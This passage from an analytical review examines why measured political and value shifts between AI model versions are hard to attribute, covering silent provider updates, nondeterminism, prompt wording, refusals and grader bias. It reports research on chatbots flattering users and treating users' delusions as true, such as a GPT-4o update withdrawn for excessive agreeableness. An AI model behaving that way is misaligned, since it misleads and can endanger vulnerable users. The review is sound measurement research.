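Differences in size may explain some of the conflict. Kirgis cannot separate size from release date, because the more capable models in his sample also tend to be newer. Exler and colleagues can separate the two, and in their data a model's size matters about four times as much as its generation. If larger ChatGPT models also leaned further left, a smaller successor would appear to have moved right even if OpenAI had changed nothing else. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its GPT snapshots, so nobody outside the company can check this for the ones that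 Liu and colleagues tested.

The tests also measure different things. Phan and colleagues' consistency score, for instance, does not measure moderation. In a separate test, they asked some of the models to choose between pairs of American policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale with simulated politicians, where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0 and Grok 4.3 scored +3.0. GPT-5.5 was the furthest of the three from the centre, at −8.0, yet it had the highest consistency score. A developer's models could therefore become more consistent and more left-wing at the same time.

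Neutral answers cause trouble even when two tests both claim to measure left and right. The Wahl-O-Mat calculation scores each statement by

agreement = 1 − ½ × |party's answer − model's answer|

where yes counts as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2. A neutral answer gives half a point of agreement with every party that said yes or no, and a full point with any party that was itself neutral. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would therefore end up closest to whichever parties had been neutral most often, wherever they sit in parliament. On a test that scores neutral answers as the midpoint, the same model would be a perfect centrist. How to treat refusals and neutral answers is a larger problem of missing data, but it is already enough to make two tests disagree about the direction of a shift.

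Giving several questionnaires to the same versions would help. *Evaluating biases in large language models over time* proposes a framework for doing this and examining how the results correlate, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as its example. If one questionnaire showed a move to the right and another a move to the left between the same two versions, the provider and the period could not explain the disagreement.

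### How much do versions ordinarily differ?

A shift of a few points is less interesting if successive versions always differ by that much. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much models ordinarily change between generations in four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They ran three generations of each on the same 200 questions from each of five tests, with three prompt templates. The tests cover truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and the refusal of unsafe requests, so they are only a rough guide to political values.

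From one generation to the next, the score on a test changed by 8.00 percentage points on average. To estimate how much of this might be noise, Fan and colleagues simulated scores for models whose chance of a correct answer stayed the same across all three generations. The simulated scores changed by only 2.22 points. The real scores fell in 19 of the 40 steps between generations. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

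The average shift differs greatly between developers. Calculated from the published scores, the average change from one version to the next was just under 4 points for Mistral and just over 11 for Qwen, although all the models in both lines had 7 billion parameters. A Mistral score would have remained roughly accurate for the next version, while a Qwen score would have been badly out of date after a few months.

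The study also treats the 6-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Yi-1.5 as the second and third generations of Yi, although they were released together. Their scores differ by an average of 8.9 points, slightly more than the typical gap between generations. Choosing a different size from the same release can therefore change a score as much as moving to the next generation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and make no claim about causes. They point out that even in the lines with a constant size, the training text, the tokenizer or the instruction tuning may have changed.

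Some value profiles appear much more stable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 150,000 queries each, using 625 scenarios, and compared the answers with World Values Survey data from about 95,000 people. They scored the models and the people on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and self-direction. The same three values (stimulation, self-direction and hedonism) rank highest for both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released about two years apart. Both models also most closely resemble the same type of survey respondent, which makes up about a tenth of the human sample.

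GPT-3.5-turbo scores 1.079 on the study's distance measure and GPT-4.1 scores 1.027, compared with a global human baseline of 0.527. Models from different companies vary far more, from 0.536 for Doubao 1.5 to 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that OpenAI's models have remained similar across generations. But newer training text and changes in post-training could each have had a larger effect that the other cancelled out.

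### When several developers' models move together

A shift in only one company's models could come from a decision made at that company. If models from several companies shift the same way, that becomes much less likely, and something they share is a better explanation.

The clearest case is in Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, which tested 18 models from six developers. The models filled in blanks in short scenarios by choosing among five options, scored from 1 to 5. Most of the scales measure a recognised failure, such as overconfidence, or sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Bosnjakovic compared four older models with newer ones from the same developers, and counted the scales on which the newer model showed less of the failure:

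| Developer | Older and newer model | Newer model lower |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 7 of 8 scales |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

That makes 26 of the 30 comparisons. Bosnjakovic calculates that this would happen by chance 3 times in 100,000, but treats the comparisons as independent. They come from only four pairs of models, and several of the scales measure varieties of sycophancy, so a model that improves on one will probably improve on the others. If each developer counts once, all four moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Some of the differences are also small, and Bosnjakovic ran each test only once. Claude's score for deferring to authority fell from 1.73 to 1.51, but its score for false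 balance fell only from 1.45 to 1.40.

If the pattern is real, one possible explanation is *common data*. All four developers train on text from the web, and later text may contain more criticism of flattering chatbots, or more examples of better answers. Bosnjakovic found no such trend in smaller updates within a generation, where the newer model scored lower on 12 of 22 scales. This is limited evidence against common data. Smaller updates can also bring newer text, but one of these, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, moved the cutoff only from July to August 2025, and one extra month of text should not be expected to have much effect.

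*Common methods* are a more natural explanation for sycophancy. Timoneda explains that models learn to flatter because the people who rate their answers tend to prefer agreement. Any developer that uses such ratings will have this problem, and can try to correct it in post-training. Bosnjakovic suggests that improvements in post-training may be responsible but did not test the idea, though the same study provides some indirect support for it. The developers ranked in a fairly consistent order on the 14 scales that measure failures, but in no consistent order on scales for opinions about subjects such as economic inequality. Companies broadly agree that flattery is a fault, but they have no such shared target for opinions.

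The third possibility is a *common test*. If researchers had given newer models an easier test, all of them would have appeared to improve. This is unlikely because Bosnjakovic's comparisons used the same questions. But newer models may react differently to an unchanged test, for instance because they are better at working out what it measures. Each scenario contained three decoy blanks to disguise its purpose. In a separate check, removing the decoys moved GPT-5's average by only 0.009 points, so either GPT-5 was not adjusting its answers to the test or the decoys did not disguise the test's purpose.

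*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) has a better way to rule out a change in test conditions. It studies writing style, but the same method would work equally well for values. Rudnicka and Juzek took texts that another team had collected from six models, mostly released in 2024. They then gave the same prompts to six models for a 2026 collection, and measured how often each model used 150 common words. They also reran one of the old models, Mistral-7B, in 2026. If new software or settings had caused a difference between the two collections, the old model's style should have changed too.

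The main dimension of style, which accounts for 37.6% of the variation, separates the older models from the newer ones. Mistral-7B scored +8.27 on it in the original texts and nearly the same in the two new runs, at +8.05 and +7.93. GPT-3.5 scored +10.79, while GPT-5.4 Mini scored −11.34. Mistral Nemo, which came out in mid-2024, was the only model in the 2026 collection to fall on the older side of the scale. Its position therefore matches its release date rather than the date on which the researchers ran it.

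Newer models in this sample write more directly and use fewer abstract nouns, a shared change of style that the test did not create. Other habits changed differently at different companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, more than the earlier Haiku, whereas in the GPT family disclaimers fell to 0.2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Haiku's use of contractions also rose from about 2,550 per million words to more than 30,000, while GPT-5.4 Mini used only slightly more than GPT-4o. Newer web text alone would not explain these differences, since both companies presumably had access to much of it.

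By the same reasoning, the cause of Kirgis's result is less clear. The growing distance between models' and Americans' moral views could come from shared methods, such as training models to avoid offensive answers, or from the models' greater size. Shared training data is also a serious possibility, because the human ratings come from a study published in 2015. If Americans' moral views have changed since then, models trained on later text could reflect that change and so have moved away from the old ratings. A new survey using the same scenarios would show whether the models have moved away from Americans' current views or only from their views of a decade ago.

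When models from several developers shift in the same way, on any subject, the agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from independent experiments would be. The companies train on much of the same text, read the same research and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models. Differences between the companies may be more informative, since a strong effect of common data should appear at all of them. For sycophancy, I think common methods are the most likely explanation, but the four pairs of models cannot rule out others.

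### What each design leaves open

The table applies the three causes defined at the beginning to each comparison. "Generation" includes model size, and "prompt era" covers changes in the test and in the software around the model.

| Study | Measured shift | Generation | Training date | Prompt era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 answered 97.6%, then 22.1% | Open | Unlikely in three months | Unlikely |
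| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT moved right, within the libertarian left | Open | Open | Unlikely |
| *Changing Tunes* | Small move right at three developers, more hedging | Open | Open | Open between releases |
| Phan and colleagues | Consistency rose and fell | Open | Cannot easily explain the reversals | Default settings may differ |
| Timoneda | Grok stopped siding with liberals on abortion | Open | Open | Unlikely |
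| Fan and colleagues | 8 points per step, up or down | Open | Open | Chat templates differ in some steps |
| Exler and colleagues | Llama 3 was 3 points left of Llama 2 | Open, at similar size | Open | Unlikely |
| Kirgis | Larger, newer models further from Americans | Open | Open | Unlikely |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1 nearly alike | Open, may cancel | Open, may cancel | Unlikely |
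| Bosnjakovic | Fewer failures on 26 of 30 comparisons | Open | Open | Unlikely |
| Rudnicka and Juzek | Style differs between 2024 and 2026 models | Open | Open | Nearly excluded by the rerun |

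## How much do answers change while the model's name stays the same?

Comparing two named versions makes sense only if each name refers to a single model, and often it doesn't. In January 2025 OpenAI moved the data cutoff of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024 and kept the name. Anyone who put the same questions to "GPT-4o" in the app before and after that update was testing models with different training data.

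### What a provider can change

The most obvious reason answers might change under the same name is that the developer has updated the model's weights. OpenAI updated GPT-4o again on 25 April 2025, then reversed the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. A researcher who measured flattery that week would have been testing a version that was about to be withdrawn.

The weights can also stay the same while the system around them changes. ChatGPT uses a *router* to decide which model answers a message, and it has sent sensitive parts of conversations to a different model from the rest. In January 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's personality through its system prompt. That month it also shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at some settings, and from 10 January to 4 February it accidentally shortened it at another. A chatbot with a search tool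 can also change its answer because the web has changed.

Answers can also change because of the serving software, which runs the model on the provider's computers and includes safety filters. OpenAI (2023) says it may update the numerical configuration of this infrastructure a few times a year. Its guidance describes a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each answer that identifies the combination of weights and infrastructure. Even when the fingerprint and all the settings match, there is a small chance that two answers will differ.

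How much of this a researcher can hold constant depends on how they reach the model:

| Access route | What stays constant | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat interface | The question and any visible settings | Weights, router, system prompt, search tools, reasoning effort, serving software |
| Updatable API name | The question, the researcher's own system prompt and chosen settings | Weights, default settings, serving software |
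| Dated snapshot in the API | The same, plus the weights if the provider keeps its promise | Default settings, safety filters, serving software |
| Downloaded weights | Everything, if the researcher also keeps the software and hardware | Nothing, unless the researcher changes it |

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a pointer or a snapshot. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is a pointer to the latest dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its model IDs with that generation. At OpenAI, "gpt-5.6" is a pointer to one member of a family, according to the company's changelog. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the documentation and contracts of six companies that provide or host models and found that none of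 the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

### Noise when nothing has changed

The baseline for any such change is how much answers vary when the system stays the same. Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model choose the most likely next token every time. But providers process many users' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

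Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts at temperature 0. GPT-4o mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, gave about seven different texts per 30 runs (24%). For Llama 3.1 8B, running on Nicholson's own hardware, the figure was 9%. At temperature 0.7, both models worded nearly every answer differently. The temperature 0 results suggest that running a model locally gives steadier answers, but the evidence is weak because the two models differ in more than where they run. The percentages also include changes in wording that don't affect the model's position.

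The best baseline for judgments comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), which used ordinary chat interfaces, where the fewest things stay constant. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev gave two prompts to five chatbot configurations twice a day: Mistral's Vibe in its Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

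One prompt listed 40 actions by American presidents from Barack Obama to Donald Trump's second term. The chatbot had to score each action's effect on the long-term flourishing of the US population from −5 to +5, state its confidence and add a short comment. The other prompt asked it to score 15 hypothetical reforms, such as term limits for Supreme Court judges, from 1 to 5. The two prompts produced 16,500 judgments over the month.

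Each run started in a fresh temporary chat, so earlier conversations could not affect it. The second run of the day followed immediately after the first, with the items in the same order. The order changed every day. Vasilyev then averaged the absolute differences between pairs of scores for the same presidential action:

| Comparison | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, two runs on one day | 0.27 to 0.39; Mistral 0.55 |
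| Same chatbot, consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 more than on one day |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62; Mistral about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| Opus 5 at its two effort settings, same day | 0.38 |

The new order of the items probably caused the jump between consecutive days. One more day of news can hardly change the verdict on a law passed in 2010, and the jump appeared for every chatbot. Vasilyev concedes that the design can't fully separate the effects of order and date, since they always changed together. Running a second, reshuffled list on the same day would have separated them.

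Excluding Mistral, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points in the 24 days after that first day. Most of the 25-day difference therefore already existed between two runs made minutes apart, or appeared when the list was reshuffled. Judgments differed less between runs nearly a month apart than between chatbots from different companies.

Averages over many items were even steadier. All five configurations scored the actions of Obama and Joe Biden positively on average and those of both Trump administrations negatively, and they ranked the four administrations in the same order. Vasilyev chose the actions with the help of Opus 5, one of the models under test, so the averages partly depend on which actions that model treats as important. The choice of actions matters less for measuring stability.

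The average absolute difference between scores can stay the same even when the scores have shifted. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to score an action 2 or 3, so two of its scores differ by 0.5 on average. If the chance of a 3 later rises to 75%, its mean score increases by 0.25, but an early score and a late one still differ by 0.5 on average. Tracking values therefore also requires comparing daily means, which show the direction of a change as well as its size.

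### Three changes in the chatbots

The daily means showed three changes that lasted for days. Here "strength" is the average size of the action scores, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

| Chatbot | Measure | Ordinary days, or before | Unusual days, or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Length of comments, in characters | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | Average reform score | 3.67 | 3.41 |
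| Mistral | Length of comments on actions | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Mistral | Strength of action scores | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Mistral | Confidence in action scores | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Opus 5, high effort | Strength of action scores | 2.80 | 2.04 |
| Opus 5, high effort | Share of actions scored 0 | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Opus 5, maximum effort | Strength of action scores | 2.89 | 1.97 |
| Opus 5, maximum effort | Share of actions scored 0 | 2.5% | 14.3% |

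Vasilyev also asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff each day. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were longer and it rated the reforms as less important and less contested. The most convincing evidence that these changes are linked comes from 22 September, in the middle of the episode, when Sonnet 5 answered January again. The length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were also returned to normal that day, then moved away from normal again the next day.

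A model's account of its own training cutoff is unreliable, and a rewritten system prompt could also change it. But the answers changed together, so Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Sonnet's scores for the presidential actions hardly changed, so a study that asked only about those would have missed the shift.

Mistral's change has a documented cause. On 27 September the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its interface, which to the user looked mainly like a renamed menu option. The old Think mode ran on a named family of reasoning models, but the documentation for its replacement doesn't identify the model. Mistral's scores became milder and moved closer to those of the other chatbots, and its two daily runs agreed more often.

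The Opus episode is the most troubling for anyone who tracks values. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers about all four administrations at both effort settings. On a left–right measure, this would have looked like a move to the centre. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev was still using Opus 5. Neither the model's stated cutoff nor the published system prompt had changed. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the cause.

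Vasilyev picked out the five unusual days after seeing the data, which overstates the significance of any test on them. He therefore compared all the days before the release date with all the days after it, and 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly. A team that tested Opus 5 during that week and Opus 5.5 a week later could easily have mistaken a temporary oddity in the old version's service for an effect of the new version.

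### An API name tested two months apart

Using the API instead of the app avoids some of these changes, but the largest can still happen if the provider can update the model behind a name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages users who show signs of delusion or mania. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 opening messages. Graders then marked good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

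In a benchmark run in mid-August 2025, "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When a later study used the same openings and the same model name in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

GPT-4o is a useful check because it went through the same procedure on both occasions, and its results were roughly the same. If the simulated user or the grader had changed, GPT-4o's scores should probably have moved too.

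A likely explanation is an update to GPT-5 Instant that, according to OpenAI's release notes, began rolling out on 3 October 2025. OpenAI had trained the updated model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and point people to crisis services. It describes "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time. If the October tests reached the updated model, the reversal is a generation effect, even though the model's name stayed the same. But "early October" may include days before the update, and other changes could have come between the two tests. Kaplan adds that the study doesn't report the smallest change it could have detected, though noise is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

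The same study shows why researchers shouldn't switch access routes halfway through a series. OpenAI offered these API names so that outsiders could test the models in ChatGPT, yet the two routes gave different results. Human graders scored bad behaviour per turn, weighted by severity:

| | Through the API | In the chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 |

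The improvement from one model to the next is 10.75 points through the API but only 5.14 in the app. The app is closer to what users encounter, while the API gives the researcher more control. Both figures are valid, but a study that used the API for one model and the app for the other couldn't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing how it was accessed.

### A dated snapshot after a year

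Facchini tested OpenAI's snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", which should have been much more stable. The test was a fairness audit, which checks whether a system treats people differently because of who they are. The model read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university, running each of the 216 combinations 25 times.

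The first round took place on 14 September 2025 and the second exactly a year later, with byte-for-byte identical prompts. A third followed five weeks after that. The table gives some of the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average investments, divided by the spread of the amounts. A d of 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

| Effect on the investment | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
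|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than a less prestigious one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name rather than white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university rather than American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university rather than American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The premium for an elite university shrank by about a fifth, and the premium for French names vanished. Both changed at least four times as much over the year as over the following five weeks. Facchini tested nine effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005).

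The evidence for any single effect is weaker than 5,400 answers per round would suggest, because those answers involve only 36 founder names, three for each combination of sex and origin. Different names might have given a different result. When Facchini treats the names as the sample and corrects for testing nine effects, no individual change is statistically significant. In the first round, Facchini's software also did not store the model label returned with each answer, so only the saved code shows which snapshot the software requested.

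Claude Fable 5.1's premium for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over five weeks between September and October 2026, and this change did survive the corrections. The label returned with each answer matched the requested model throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same period, but it had risen from 0.27 in the first half of the September run to 0.42 in the second. The overall figures for the two dates don't show that rise. Facchini interprets the pattern as instability rather than drift.

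Still, the elite premium was positive in all 16 runs, across five developers. The dated snapshot's main bias kept the same direction for a year, although the bias's exact size and some smaller effects did not last. For a value tracker, this is a reason to trust the direction of a snapshot's bias more than its precise size.

### How to read a series

Two tests can show that a model's answers changed, but a daily series can also show how they changed. A sudden step that lasts suggests a discrete event, such as new weights or a new system prompt. A step that reverses after a few days looks more like a rollback or a temporary change in routing. Random variation around a constant level can occur without any such event. A slow trend is the hardest pattern to explain when the weights are frozen and the model has no web access, because nothing inside the model is changing. It may come from a succession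 of small updates or from how the researcher collected the data.

Mistral accounts moved to the new interface in phases from 14 September. Vasilyev had one account and saw a sudden change. A team that averaged over hundreds of accounts might have seen a gradual one, as more accounts switched each day. The choice of graph can also make a sudden change look gradual. Vasilyev plots the difference between answers against the number of days between them, and the curve for Mistral rises steadily even though the chatbot changed only once. It rises because pairs of days that are further apart are more likely to span the change. One in 29 pairs spans it when the days are one day apart, half do at ten days, and all do from 16 days.

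The timing of tests matters too. Weekly testing, as in *Changing Tunes*, would have caught the Opus episode at most once, and would have missed it if the test fell on one of the two ordinary days.

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues collected a much larger series of answers. They queried 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 questions built from 573 originals. To compare free-form answers, they converted each into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from that model's average answer to the same question over the whole period.

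The answers drifted gradually, varied irregularly from day to day even at temperature 0, and changed suddenly on three dates. The sudden change on 2 October appeared only in GPT-4o, just as OpenAI moved that API name from its May snapshot to its August one. Since the dates match and the other models showed no such change, attributing it to the new snapshot is about as well supported as an outside attribution can be.

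The step on 3 September shows that a matching date is not enough to identify a cause. OpenAI's release notes record an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that day, but Cen and colleagues were using the API. Answers from several Claude models also changed, including those from a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two competitors are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day. The researchers' own software is a plausible cause, because the answers from the Perplexity model in their study changed that day too. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers did not, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Cen and colleagues leave the cause open, as they do for the step on 24 September.

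They had also tried to separate changes in the models from changes in the world. They asked some questions about matters that the campaign should not affect, such as a candidate's record before 2024, and others about current developments. If only the answers about current developments changed, the news would seem to be responsible. But on 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed only on those questions, although it had no access to the internet.

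A model's answers can also change while the line on the graph stays flat. When Cen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a search tool, the steps disappeared, apparently because their length limit cut off many answers before they reached the point. Their distance measure can also miss a change. If a model gave one answer for the first half of the period and another for the second half, both would be equally far from its average, so the graph would show no step.

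### When the provider does not explain

Even when we know when a model's answers suddenly changed, the answers alone don't show which part of the system changed. Facchini could not tell from the outputs whether OpenAI had altered the software around GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind its name. OpenAI's documents allow for changes in the serving software, but none records a change that would explain the result.

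So not every change in answers under a constant model name is a prompt-era effect. A change caused by a new system prompt or safety filter would count as one, but the October update to GPT-5 changed the build, and GPT-4o's January 2025 update brought newer training data along with other improvements. Without OpenAI's published notes, a researcher with a perfect daily record of GPT-4o's answers could have dated that update to the day without knowing that the training data had changed.

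## How much of a shift comes from the prompts and the grading?

A model's score can change because the provider has changed the model it offers under the same name, or because a researcher has changed the prompt wording, the answer format or the grader.

### Making a model choose

The Political Compass Test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found twelve earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option.

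Without such a prompt, none of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested answered reliably. A version of Mistral 7B was the most compliant, picking an option for 75.8% of the propositions. Three of the four GPT snapshots never picked one, and the fourth did so once. The team then tried four increasingly forceful instructions, from asking for the label only to adding that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral complied every time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when threats were added. The GPT-3.5 snapshots mostly complied. The GPT-4 snapshots gave few or no valid answers under any of the instructions, and the newer one complied less.

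A prompt that works on one version of a model can fail on the next. A researcher comparing successive versions must either rewrite the prompt, which changes the test, or keep it and lose most of the newer model's answers. Providers can also override prompts that restrict the answer format. In its 2025 system prompt for Grok, xAI told the model that when a subjective political question forces a format, "you may ignore those user-imposed restrictions".

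Small changes in wording can shift a model's score even when it complies. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view on the following proposition?", and tried them on two models. One of the models was the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, which Liu and colleagues had found to be further right than its predecessors. It scored −3.2 on the economic axis and −4.4 on the social axis when told to state its opinion, but −1.5 and −1.9 when asked how it "perceives" the proposition. For both models, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own 2020 chart.

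No fixed correction would remove this effect, because it varies by model. Of each model's two most distant results, asking how the model "perceives" the propositions produced the less left-wing one for GPT-3.5 but the more left-wing one for Mistral (−6.0, against −3.6). If two versions of one model also respond differently to wording, rewording the question could widen, close or reverse the gap between them.

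The format of the question also affects the answers. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every switch was from agreeing to disagreeing. The multiple-choice format seems to encourage agreement, or the writing task seems to encourage disagreement, or both. About two-thirds of the switches on economic propositions moved the answer to the right. A new version of a model could therefore appear to have moved right only because it was less prone to agree with multiple-choice statements.

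Those models date from 2023, but format still affects newer ones. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages of rising pressure, and compared their answers with those to direct questions. Graders rated how firmly each answer took a stance, from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 for direct questions and 4.47 for role-play. Rewording a scenario also made more difference in the later stages.

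The models' overall political lean was much steadier, moving by an average of 0.61 points on a 200-point scale from the first stage to the last. No model moved by more than 8.5 points. So, at least within one kind of scenario, changing the format may affect how strongly a model expresses its positions much more than which side it takes.

### When the test is in the training data

Another weakness of old tests is that newer models may have been trained on them. The Political Compass propositions are public, and so are the papers that report how ChatGPT scored on them. A model with a later data cutoff has had more chances to train on both. It could learn which answers people expect from a chatbot, or which answers researchers have criticised, without its positions changing more broadly.

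Recognising a paper can affect how a model reviews it. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and separately tested whether models remembered papers whose acceptance decisions were already public. From titles alone, Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 decided papers and made no mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected. For the main comparison, Guo used papers still under review, so no model could have learned the decisions.

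Contamination is harder to detect for a questionnaire than for essays. One method is to give a model the first 150 words of a document and check whether it continues with the original text. A proposition is a single sentence, too short for this method, and a model that can recite it may still give the same answer it would have given without seeing it in training. Comparing the model's answers to the famous propositions with its answers to new ones on the same issues would be more informative.

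Contamination is hard to assign to just one of the three causes. It enters with newer training text, so it resembles a training-date effect, but it disappears if the researcher writes new questions. A training-date effect that appears only on published questions is weak evidence about the model's values in general.

### Refusals as missing answers

If a model declines some questions, its average depends on which ones. Suppose an invented questionnaire has 30 economic questions, on which a model averages −2, and 30 questions on more heated subjects, on which it averages −6. Its overall score is −4. The next version has exactly the same positions but declines 20 of the heated questions. Its score now depends on what the researcher does with the gaps:

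| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Old version | New version | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the average | −4 | −3 | 1 point right |
| Count each as 0 | −4 | −2 | 2 points right |
| Compare only questions both versions answered | −3 | −3 | None |

The third treatment works here because I assumed the model's average is the same on the heated questions it still answers as on those it declines. It would fail if the model declined the questions on which its position was most extreme, because the remaining answers would then look milder even on a matched list.

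A researcher who doesn't want to make assumptions about the missing answers can calculate the worst cases. On a scale from −10 to 10, if a model answers a share r of the questions with an average of m, its average over all of them must lie between

r × m − 10 × (1 − r) and r × m + 10 × (1 − r)

The width of this range is 20 × (1 − r). At the 97.6% response rate that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot, it would be about half a point. At the June snapshot's 22.1%, it would be 15.6 points, so the data could rule out very little. Guo applied the same reasoning to missing and excluded reviews. The smallest fall in the share of accepted papers in any version comparison was 43 percentage points. Assuming the least favourable rating for every missing or excluded review reduced that fall only to 38 points, so the result does not depend on those reviews.

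"Refusal" is also a misleading label for many of these gaps. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the answers that their scoring had rejected. Only 6% were outright refusals, while 63% argued both sides and 22% argued for one side. Discarding the one-sided answers removes positions that the model expressed.

### Comparing versions on real conversations

Researchers could avoid artificial questions by studying what models say to real users, but then the users choose the prompts, and people who prefer different versions of a model may want different things from it.

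The best illustration comes from Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*. This team, based at Anthropic, analysed several hundred thousand conversations with Claude that called for some judgment. A language model labelled each one by how Claude had treated the values the user expressed, from strong support to strong resistance, which includes refusing a request. Most of the main sample came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team collected separate samples for 3.7 Sonnet and 3 Opus, then compared two common tasks across all three:

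| Share of conversations | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Strong support, all tasks | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |

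Opus resisted its users at least three times as often as the Sonnet models did over all tasks, but slightly less often in both matched tasks. A difference in the mix of tasks can produce a reversal like this by itself. For example, if a model strongly resists in 9.4% of creative-writing conversations and 0.7% of software ones, its overall rate is 2.4% when 20% of its conversations are creative writing and the rest are software. With those proportions reversed, the same behavior gives an overall rate of 7.7%.

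Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" after matching. Their figures show that Opus gave strong support more often in creative writing and expressed values more often in software tasks, but they don't show more frequent strong resistance. The matching covers only these two tasks. Creative writing made up about 15% of the Opus sample and had a below-average rate of resistance, and software tasks had no resistance, so Opus must have resisted more often in other tasks. It is unknown whether the Sonnet models would have done the same with those requests. Creative writing is also a broad category, and Opus users may have asked for different kinds of stories than Sonnet users did.

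### When the grader changes

Even a grader that never changes may score a neutral answer away from zero. Khetan and Khetan gave their three graders a deliberately balanced answer to score from −100 (entirely right-wing) to 100 (entirely left-wing). Its average score was 15.5. Seven of the eight models they tested scored between 25 and 39, so a good part of their apparent left-wing lean may come from the graders.

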